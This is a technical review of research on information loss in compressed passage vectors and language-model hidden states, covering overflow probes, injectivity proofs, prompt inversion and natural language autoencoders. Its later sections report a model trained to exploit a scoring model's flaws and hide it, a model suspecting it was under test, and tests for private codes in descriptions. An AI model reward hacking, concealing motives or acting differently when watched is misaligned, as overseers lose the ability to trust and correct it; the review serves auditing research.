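A statistic that ignores the question should be a weak detector, because the same vector can be good enough for one question and not for another. Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, give an example from their tests of xRAG. In the source, a woman married the composer Nikos Karvelas in May 1983. When the researchers asked the reader model to rebuild the sentence from its vector, it gave the date as May 1985 and described Karvelas as a "composer and lyricist". On this evidence, the vector is good enough for "Whom did she marry?" but not for "In what year?", yet Hoyer sparsity gives both questions the same score.

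Across 450 texts of one to ten sentences, the reconstructions contained only 28% of the named entities (including dates and numbers) in the originals. They retained 39% of places, the highest share of any type, but only 22% of dates. Łajewska and colleagues think these details are lost because xRAG's embeddings come from a search model, which learned to match documents by topic. They also found that differently worded requests produced very different reconstructions, so a wrong date in one reconstruction does not prove that the right one is missing from the vector.

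A score that doesn't depend on the question can only do better than chance if some vectors fail on more of their questions than others. Suppose every vector in a test has enough information to answer one of its two questions but not the other. The overflow cases and the sound cases then have the same set of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5, even if the score perfectly measures how much information each vector holds.

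Some compressed vectors evidently carry warning signs, because the passage-only probe reached 0.65 to 0.69 without seeing the question. That is 0.12 to 0.13 above the shape statistics, while adding the question gained only another 0.04 to 0.07. Most of the best probe's advantage over the shape statistics therefore comes from information in the passage's vectors that those three statistics discard. Some of that information may just be the passage's topic, since a model has better prior knowledge of some topics than others.

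### What the trained probes learn

Belikova and colleagues conclude that detecting overflow requires a model of how the question and the passage interact. However, a linear probe did about as well as more complex ones, and its score has the form

score = w · x + u · q + b

where x is the passage's vector, q is the question's vector, and w, u and b are learned. The question adds the same amount to the score whichever passage it is paired with. Such a probe can learn that some passages and some questions are risky, but it cannot learn that a particular vector lacks the date that a particular question asks for. More complex probes could in principle learn this, but they typically changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. Vectors from inside the reader model, where attention has already combined the question with the passage, raised the average only from 0.716 to 0.722.

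Belikova and colleagues' probes may partly have learned which questions are easy. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a model's activations just after it had read a trivia question, and these predicted whether it would answer correctly. Belikova and colleagues removed the questions that the model got wrong even with the full passage. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a question that the model can answer from prior knowledge will rarely count as an overflow, whatever the vector contains. A probe given only the question would show how large this effect is, but their study did not include one.

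Probes that used the retrieval embeddings before the projector changed them already reached 0.69 to 0.70. Much of the signal is therefore present before xRAG produces the compressed vector, so a system can predict overflow before it runs the reader model.

### Using a probe in practice

Skoltech, the Moscow institute where most of the researchers work, describes the intended use in *Russian researchers have found a way to optimize AI models*. When the probe predicts an overflow, the system can give the reader model the original text or search for other documents. A false alarm does little harm, since the model only has to read a passage it would have read anyway without compression.

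Missed overflows are the larger problem. A detector with an AUROC of 0.72 might catch about half of the overflows while flagging 20% of the vectors that haven't overflowed, so Skoltech's claim that incorrect data will not reach the answer is too strong. The shape statistics, with an AUROC of 0.57, might catch 28% of the overflows at the same false alarm rate, while flagging vectors at random would catch 20%.

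The results come from one compressor, one seven-billion-parameter reader model and questions with short answers found in the text. Belikova and colleagues expect similar results with other compressors but have not tested any. They state that xRAG's training data included all three question sets, although the original xRAG paper does not list HotpotQA. The probes did about as well on HotpotQA as on the other two, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

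Newer compressors may also fail differently. *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (2026) introduces DEX-Comp, which shortens passages by a factor of 16. With the same reader model family, answers based on its compressed passages were better than answers based on the full text on all five question sets tested, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The definition of overflow does not count cases where the vector works better than the passage. A probe trained on xRAG's mistakes may also be of little use for a compressor that makes different ones.

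## Whether a model's hidden state loses its input at all

The probes for xRAG test whether a vector that replaces a passage is missing content. The same question applies to a language model's own hidden state, because the model predicts each next token from a single vector, the activation at the last token after the last layer. This *final state* has the same size whether the prompt is ten tokens long or ten thousand. One mathematical result implies that the final state always identifies the prompt exactly, while another implies that some long prompts become impossible to tell apart. The two results are compatible, for a reason that limits what a successful reconstruction can prove.

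### Different prompts have different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a transformer almost certainly gives every prompt a different final state. A function is *injective* if it never gives two inputs the same output. The result is surprising because some parts of a transformer are not injective. Normalisation, for example, rescales vectors, so two vectors that differ only in length can become identical. But there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and a continuous space has more than enough points to give each one a different state.

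The proof has five steps:

1. Take two different prompts, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the final state for s in a model with parameters θ, and let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². The prompts collide wherever h(θ) = 0.
2. A transformer's calculations consist of sums, products, exponentials and other smooth operations. This makes h a *real-analytic* function of the parameters, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*. A set of measure zero has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
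3. The function h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, some choice of parameters makes the final state little more than a copy of the last token's input vector. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position.
4. Training starts from random parameters, which have zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero.
5. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can stretch or bend a region of parameters, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps.

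A model with one parameter illustrates the second and fourth steps. If h(θ) = (θ² − 2)², the prompts collide only when θ is √2 or −√2, and a random draw from a normal distribution has zero probability of equalling either value. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their collision sets also has measure zero.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends it to every layer but notes that the guarantee for training does not cover low-precision updates or clipping (capping the size of updates). Both are common. Developers could also force a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector.

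### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last token's activations for every pair of prompts, about five billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The table shows the smallest distances in four of the models.

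| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma-3 1B, and again none collided.

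These tests are large, but they leave out the cases most relevant to information loss. The first compares randomly chosen documents, which usually differ almost everywhere, and the second changes only the last token, which feeds directly into the final state. A harder test would change one word, such as a drug's name, in the middle of a long document.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. Suppose the vocabulary contains only the letters a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at position 1 depends only on the first letter. SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and finds that only "a" gives the observed state. It then runs the model on "aa", "ab" and "ac", compares their states at position 2 with the observed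 one, and finds that "ab" matches.

Recovering one letter at a time shortens the search. A ten-letter prompt needs at most 30 trials, although 59,049 prompts of that length are possible. With a real vocabulary, SIPIT uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

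However, SIPIT needs the states at every position, not just the final one. Twenty tokens produce twenty vectors, each calculated partly from the token at its own position, so the model does not have to compress the prompt. According to the theorem, the final state alone should also identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from that state to future work.

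*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a different search that also uses every position. At each position, the search adjusts a free input vector until the model's state matches the observed state, then looks for a real token nearby. On ten-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. In a direct comparison, SIPIT was at least 27 times faster and recovered every prompt, so the failures came from the search rather than from missing information.

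Most errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. The input vectors for these tokens lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover.

The slower method can also check each reconstruction without labels or the original text. The researchers feed each recovered token back into the model and measure how far the resulting state is from the observed one. The cumulative error stays around 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts. It jumps after a wrong token, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for correct prompts. The check requires the same model and its states at every position, and the researchers tested it only on short English prompts in one small model.

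### Recovering text from a single state

Recovering text from the last token's activation alone is a better test of compression, because that activation has to represent the whole prompt. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert this activation, usually taken from a middle layer, into inputs for a second language model, which then generated a reconstruction of the text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the word overlap with the original (ROUGE-1) was between 0.45 and 0.64, depending on the models.

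With Llama-3.1-8B, overlap fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. The reconstructions preserved the topic better than the wording. One passage introduced a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards and mentioned 18 films. Its reconstruction described submissions to the 80th Academy Awards and mentioned 14 films.

The second model's prior knowledge alone could not explain these results, because performance collapsed when the researchers trained the system on activations paired with unrelated texts. But as with a failed probe, the system's errors do not prove that the activation lacked the missing details.

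### How long prompts become indistinguishable

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a result that seems to contradict injectivity. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more. If information about position fades with distance, the final states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. The researchers call this *representational collapse*.

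This happens because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose one entry of a state is the plain average of 1,000 tokens that each contribute 1. Changing one contribution to 0 lowers the average from 1 to 0.999. Many language models store numbers in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format in which the closest numbers to 1 are about 0.9961 and 1.0078, so 0.999 rounds to 1 and the change is lost. With 500 tokens, the average would be 0.998, which is just low enough to round to 0.9961, so the stored value would change.

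Real attention can give an important token much more weight than the rest, but for a given gap in scores, that token's share of the weight shrinks as the text grows. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so a token whose score is 5 higher than all the others gets about 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 0.15% among 100,000. *Sparse* attention avoids this dilution because it can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that sparse attention can keep states distinct as the text grows.

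Barbero and colleagues measured the collapse in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the 1s in a row of 1s. With only about 50 digits in the row, adding another 1 changed the final state by an amount close to the limit of the number format's precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied, and in a similar copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Repetitive text is therefore the worst case, and ordinary documents should be less vulnerable.

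In a related test, Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, had to give the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero. It began answering "one" at around 300 digits. Its answers improved considerably when it was given a hint that the digit was not necessarily a one. The zero may still have been available at its own position and the model had failed to use it, but the hint also made zero a better guess.

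### How far one word's influence reaches

Barbero and colleagues also studied how sensitive the final state is to each input token. Information can reach the last position by many routes, because each layer can either leave it where it is or pass it to a later position. In simplified form, their result is

influence of token i ≤ C × sum over routes of the attention weights multiplied along each route

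where C is a constant. In a three-layer model reading five tokens, there are 15 routes from the first token to the last position but only one from the last token. The researchers use the term *over-squashing* for the resulting loss of sensitivity to some tokens. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a token with many routes may still have little influence if the attention weights along them are small.

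In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) gave models a row of 190 zeros and changed some of the digits at random. Changes near the end affected the next token most, and changes near the beginning had almost no effect. Counting routes alone would suggest the opposite. Barbero and colleagues expect trained models to favour recent tokens, which could explain the difference.

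Pasten and colleagues also prove a broader form of collapse. They object that the 2024 theorem covers only a repeated last token and makes an assumption about position that does not hold in standard use. Their theorem covers any two prompts of the same length with the same last token. For any tolerance ε, there is a share δ, the same for every prompt length, such that changing at most that share of the tokens shifts the model's output probabilities by at most ε. If δ were 1%, for example, changing one token could shift the probabilities by more than ε in a 50-token prompt but not in a 1,000-token one.

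The theorem does not give the value of δ for real models, and δ could be so small that it matters only for extremely long texts. The experiment with zeros does not settle this either. Changing a single digit did not change any model's next token in 100 trials, but "0" is still a sensible continuation of 189 zeros and a single 1.

Trained models appear to limit this mixing of information. Many of their attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, called an *attention sink*, which is often a marker with no meaning of its own. The sink usually contributes little, so a head that attends to it changes very little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread to other positions much more when they removed the marker from the start of the prompt.

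One prediction is that larger models need stronger attention sinks, because information passes through more layers and heads. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average rose from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. Sinks help keep the states at different positions distinct, but they also limit how much a single word affects the rest of the text. A detail may therefore stay mostly at its own position, where a later token has to attend to it directly.

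### Why both theorems can be true

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the distance between the final states of two different prompts is almost certainly greater than zero. Barbero and colleagues prove that this distance can approach zero as the prompts grow. Both results can hold at once. For example, a distance of 1/n is positive at every prompt length n but eventually becomes smaller than any rounding error.

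Von Strauss calculates how much rounding is safe. Let m be the smallest distance between any two states in a set of prompts. If rounding moves every state by less than m/2, no two can merge. When each of a state's d entries is rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, this is guaranteed if

step < m / √d

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per state, and the smallest last-layer distance in the collision tests was 0.620. Any step below 0.620 / √4,096, or about 0.0097, would therefore keep those prompts distinct. Larger steps might also keep them distinct, but the formula does not guarantee it.

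In von Strauss's tests on up to 100,000 texts, rounding the states to 8 bits per entry caused no collisions. Rounding to 4 bits caused 1,713 pairs to collide in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit *weights*, but rounding the weights produces a slightly different model and doesn't directly merge states, as rounding the states can.

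Von Strauss also reports that the distance between two states, divided by the number of positions at which their prompts differ, shrinks as prompts get longer. This is weaker evidence of collapse than it seems. Two unrelated texts differ at most positions, so this ratio would fall with length even if the distance stayed the same.

Some different prompts of the same length must share a hidden state once that length is great enough, because there are then more possible prompts than states. A state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this limit at lengths above about 3,860 tokens. Nearly all of these prompts are meaningless strings of tokens, however, and it does not follow that any two real documents share a state.

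For real documents, states that are close but distinct are probably a bigger problem than exact collisions. *TIDE* (2026) compared a one-billion-parameter Llama model's states for sentences that differed by one token. The states for years such as 1847 and 1849, or for the painkillers ibuprofen and acetaminophen, stayed very close through all but the last few layers. A later calculation can fail to distinguish such details even though the states are never identical.

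### Recovering a prompt is not the same as using it

If every prompt has its own final state, the mutual information between prompt and state is as high as it can be, so by Shannon's measure nothing is lost. But the theorem also applies to an untrained network with random parameters. Such a network cannot answer any question about the prompt, so being able to identify a prompt from its state is not enough to make the prompt's content usable.

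SIPIT identifies the input behind a hidden state by proposing tokens, running the model on each and checking for a match. It uses the state like a fingerprint, which can identify a person among candidates but doesn't reveal their address. A model answering a question doesn't run this search. It has to extract the relevant fact with the fixed calculations in its remaining layers, and small differences between states may have no effect on those calculations.

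Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the information is still present when a probe or inversion method fails to recover it. This is true only if the differences between states survive rounding. Knowing that the information is present also does not help predict the model's behaviour, since Karim and colleagues and Tarasov and colleagues both found that models failed to use content that was present. A more powerful decoder can strengthen the evidence that information is present, but not that the model can use it. The same caution applies to natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then rebuild it from that description.

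### Predicting whether a model will cope with damaged text

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) examines the more practical question of whether hidden states can reveal that a model is about to fail. Garg and Beck damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by adding irrelevant sentences, but left the answer choices and any passage text containing the answer intact. They tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and reading comprehension.

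The models often still answered correctly. To find out how, the researchers ran a damaged prompt and replaced the activations at selected positions with those from a run of the undamaged prompt. In early layers, replacing the activations of damaged words had the largest effect on the answer. In later layers, the effect moved to undamaged words and finally to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

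They then trained a linear probe to predict failure from the last token's activation after the first layer, before the model had written anything. The probe had an average AUROC of 0.78. When they flagged the 10% of prompts that the probe rated riskiest, they caught 16% to 33% of all failures, depending on the model, and 58% to 77% of the flagged prompts failed. A system could use such a probe to decide when to return to the original text. The probe does not need an undamaged copy of the prompt, but its training requires prompts already labelled by outcome.

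The probe may succeed partly by recognising how badly a prompt is damaged. The 0.78 covers prompts with 10% to 100% damage, and heavier damage causes more failures. Other probes could tell damaged prompts from undamaged ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. As with xRAG, detecting a change to the text is much easier than detecting whether the change matters.

Closeness between states is also an ambiguous sign. In the study's small model, trained on number sequences, the final states for damaged and undamaged prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 when the model recovered and about 0.40 when it failed. Closeness is a sign of success here, because a model should treat a misspelt prompt much like the correct one. But if the damage removed the only mention of a drug allergy, the same closeness could mean that the model had filled the gap from prior knowledge. Garg and Beck's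 experiments do not cover that case, because none of their changes to the prompts altered the correct answer.

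## Describing an activation in words and rebuilding it

A probe like Garg and Beck's turns an activation into a single number, which can warn of a failure but does not show what the model has missed. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes the activation in English, so a person can read what the model seems to represent about its input at that point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. Slava Chalnev independently built a similar system, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

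An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Memory-token systems do this by turning text into vectors and back, whereas an NLA turns a vector into text and back.

### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models. The *verbalizer* writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the *target model*, whose activations the researchers want to understand. The process has five steps:

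1. Run the target model on a text and record its activation at one token position and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Put this vector in the verbalizer's prompt, where the vector for a word would normally go. The rest of the prompt asks for a description.
3. Have the verbalizer write four or five short passages, totalling under 500 tokens.
4. Give the description to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.
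5. Take the reconstructor's activation at its last token, multiply it by a learned matrix and add a learned vector. The result is the reconstruction.

Training aims to reduce the average squared distance between the two vectors:

Loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. Nobody has to label what an activation means, because the activation itself is the correct answer. The verbalizer never sees the text, so anything correct in its description must come from the activation, from prior knowledge or from a lucky guess.

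### The fraction of variance explained

A squared distance means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the error from a very simple guess. The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean of all the activations in the test. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean every time.

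Suppose there are four activations with two numbers each:

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 1.0 |

The mean activation is (0, 0), which has a squared distance of 1 from each of the four activations. The average reconstruction error is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4, so the FVE is 1 − 0.4 / 1 = 0.6. The fourth reconstruction is no closer to its activation than the mean is, but the FVE would be the same if all four reconstructions had an error of 0.4. The FVE for a whole test set therefore gives little information about how well any one activation was reconstructed.

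The score also averages over directions, so a few of them can dominate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies a different kind of autoencoder that researchers evaluate with the same formula. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction because of a few extremely large values. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. Fraser-Taliente's team scales every activation to the same length before measuring errors. This should reduce the problem, because unusually long vectors then count no more than others.

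### Training the two models

Plain copies of the target model did not work, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. One text described the arrest of Korean officials in 1519 and stopped partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary covered the text's style, its move from the arrests to a cabinet meeting, and the unfinished title.

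The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, because Claude was guessing what another model might be representing.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, as SumOne does, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. Unlike SumOne's frozen reconstructor, the NLA's reconstructor trains on the new descriptions at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from the word probabilities it had after the warm start, which helps keep its descriptions readable. FVE rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training steps, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For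 Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

Both models learn, and the loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true, so the models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as FVE increased.

### Three gaps between the source and the reader

An NLA gives two kinds of evidence about information loss. The description suggests what one position holds about a long input, and the unexplained remainder, 1 − FVE, measures how much of the activation the reconstructor could not recover from the description. However, a fact can be lost at three points between the source and the reader of the description. Suppose a model reads the invented discharge note, and the description of its final activation mentions pneumonia and doxycycline but not the penicillin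 allergy.

| Gap | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Source to activation | The activation at this position does not hold the allergy. |
| Activation to description | The activation holds the allergy, but the verbalizer left it out. |
| Description to reader | The description hints at the allergy, for example with "restricted drug choice", but the reader does not recognise the hint. |

FVE measures only the gap between the activation and its description, plus any errors by the reconstructor. An FVE of 0.6 does not mean the model has lost 40% of the note, because the activation could hold every fact while the verbalizer mentioned only a few. An activation that held only the general topic might be easy to describe, and so get a high FVE even though the allergy was gone. Like the other reconstruction scores, FVE does not weight facts by importance.

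By the data-processing inequality, a description cannot hold more information about the source than the activation does. If the descriptions of many notes identified patients with allergies better than chance, the activations must have held information about allergies. A single correct mention is weaker evidence because the verbalizer may have guessed. A missing mention, like a failed probe, is very weak evidence that the activation lacked the information.

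Chalnev's experiments show how large the gap between activation and description can be. The target model, Qwen3-8B, read sums such as "4 * 7 = ", and the verbalizer described the activation at the final space. For sums with two-digit answers, the description never gave the right answer and contained its first digit only 52% of the time. A linear probe read that digit from the same activations with 100% accuracy. Most of the descriptions just contained common numbers such as 5, 10 and 12. In a further test, a language model answered yes/no questions about a text from the description of its last activation, and Chalnev compared its accuracy with that of probes:

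| Question about the text | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is its sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Accuracy for language was close to the 50% expected by chance, probably because the verbalizer had trained only on English. It rose to 78.5% after Chalnev added text in other languages. This system was smaller than Anthropic's and limited descriptions to 128 tokens, so the gap may be a different size in Anthropic's system, but the probes show that the activations contained the facts missing from the descriptions.

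### Choosing where to look

A description covers one position, while the fact may be at another. In one of Anthropic's simulated safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random positions in each response. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the responses did. Even tokens right next to the written remark had descriptions that did not mention the suspicion.

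An NLA's descriptions also depend on the layer it is applied to. The researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a scoring model and to hide that it did so. An NLA applied just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that referred to these flaws. NLAs applied two thirds of the way through described the model's odd habits but not the reason for them.

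Checking every position is rarely practical, because each description takes up to 500 tokens to write. The researchers put the limit for a single transcript at about ten thousand tokens, which is much shorter than many agents' histories. A user therefore has to choose positions in advance and may choose the wrong ones.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduce computation by describing an average of neighbouring activations. They suggest three reasons why a description might lack a fact: the activation does not contain it, training does not reward mentioning it, or the verbalizer has not yet learned to report it. Only the first means that the fact was lost between the source and the activation. They also trained a reconstructor that used only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A description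 could therefore score well by covering the most recent words, even if it missed a fact from thousands of tokens earlier.

### Looking for hidden codes

To test for a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then gave the new versions to the reconstructor. These changes keep the meaning but should destroy any information hidden in the wording or order, so FVE should have fallen sharply if the verbalizer used such a code. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training.

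Removing contradictions from the descriptions or shortening them to two or three sentences did more damage, lowering FVE substantially. The researchers expected this because both changes delete content as well as changing its form. The result also means that contradictory statements can help the reconstructor. If one passage mentions a hospital and another mentions a pharmacy, a reader might dismiss one as a mistake, but the reconstructor could use both to produce a vector between the two.

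These tests are good evidence against codes based on wording or order, but they can't rule out a code based on meaning. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "hospital" when an activation was about a school, and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the error. Paraphrasing or translating the description would preserve the false statement, and FVE would stay high.

The researchers also considered whether the verbalizer might copy the source, which would make reconstruction easy. Some descriptions did quote sentences word for word, but the verbalizer could not have copied everything, because some training contexts were longer than a description can be. The descriptions' writing quality declined steadily during training, which is unsurprising because the reward did not include it.

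### True themes and false details

The most serious weakness the researchers found was fabrication. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on a range of texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the statements in each description that it could check against the text. These statements could be about a theme, an entity or a specific detail. For a text about Korean historical records, the statement that the content concerned records of the Joseon dynasty was about a theme, and the statement that it mentioned a historical figure named Jungjong was about an entity. An alleged quotation would be a specific detail. The NLA also claimed that this text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's royal annals. The text did not mention the annals, although the claim was clearly related to its subject.

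Statements about themes were true more often than statements about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later study, reports that 64% of this NLA's statements about themes were true, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details. Most of the false statements, like the one about the royal annals, were at least loosely related to the text. The percentages are approximate because Haiku 4.5 made some errors when judging the statements.

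Descriptions that get details wrong are poorly suited to detecting the kinds of loss that matter most. Checking whether a model has retained a dose, a date or a user's instruction requires accurate details. If three quarters of the details in a description are false, its mention of a penicillin allergy is weak evidence that the model has registered the allergy.

A false detail could come from either of the first two gaps. In one of Chalnev's examples, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The activation may have contained only the general situation, a female character giving away objects that someone is counting, and the verbalizer may have added the other details. Or the activation may have contained "Alice" and "apples", and the verbalizer may have failed to recover them. The description is the same in both cases, so telling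 them apart requires another method, such as a probe for the name.

With more training, FVE rose but the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant. Scores also improved on the researchers' other tests, which measured whether the descriptions revealed facts that the researchers knew the context implied. Some of these gains were small, such as an increase from 83% to 86% on classification questions for Opus 4.6.

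### Separating true statements from false ones

The reconstructor offers one way to check a statement without labels. If an activation holds a fact, mentioning the fact should help to rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one statement at a time and measured the increase in error:

increase = ‖h − ĥ without the statement‖² − ‖h − ĥ with it‖²

Suppose a full description gives a reconstruction error of 0.40. Deleting "Korean historical records" might raise the error to 0.46, while deleting the title of the royal annals might raise it only to 0.41. "Korean historical records" would then appear to describe the activation better than the title does.

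On average, deleting true statements raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false statements raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results varied so much between individual texts that the researchers call the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim. One difficulty is that a related false statement can help the reconstruction. The title of the royal annals still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so deleting it can increase the error even though the text never mentioned the title.

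The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each statement in the final token's description appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. Statements that recurred were more likely to be true. This fits the idea that a verbalizer extracts real content from each activation but adds different false details each time.

Neighbouring activations are similar, however, so a verbalizer can repeat the same mistake, and ten matching descriptions are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Relying on repetition would also discard true facts that appear at only one position. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to statements that recur, and confirming important findings by other means. Anthropic notes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical account of the work, that readers can catch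 false statements about a text by checking the text, but that statements about a model's internal reasoning are much harder to check.

### Does the model use what the description mentions?

A correct description, like a successful probe, does not show that the target model uses the information. To test whether it does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and observed how the model's behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model would rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and mostly rhymed with "mouse" or "house", although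 only about half of the attempts worked cleanly.

Adding the difference is more likely to work than using the reconstruction itself. When the researchers replaced the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had found that the model plans rhymes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such experiments connect an activation to behaviour, but argue that they do not establish what the activation represents.

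An NLA can also help distinguish lost information from unused information. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, as if the tool's result had never reached it. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features affect an output, confirmed this. It also showed that the model still represented the tool's result, which influenced the final answer less strongly than the model's own calculation did.

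Anthropic mainly uses NLAs for *auditing*, which means investigating a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. In tests on the model trained to exploit a scoring model, an AI investigator with an NLA but no access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Anthropic reports a success rate of under 3% without an NLA, even with other tools for examining activations. Descriptions with many errors can still be useful because an investigator can follow up promising leads and discard false ones. An automatic alarm for information loss lacks this checking step unless someone adds it.

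### Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

A *sparse autoencoder* is an older unsupervised alternative. Instead of writing a description, it represents each activation x as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|zⱼ|

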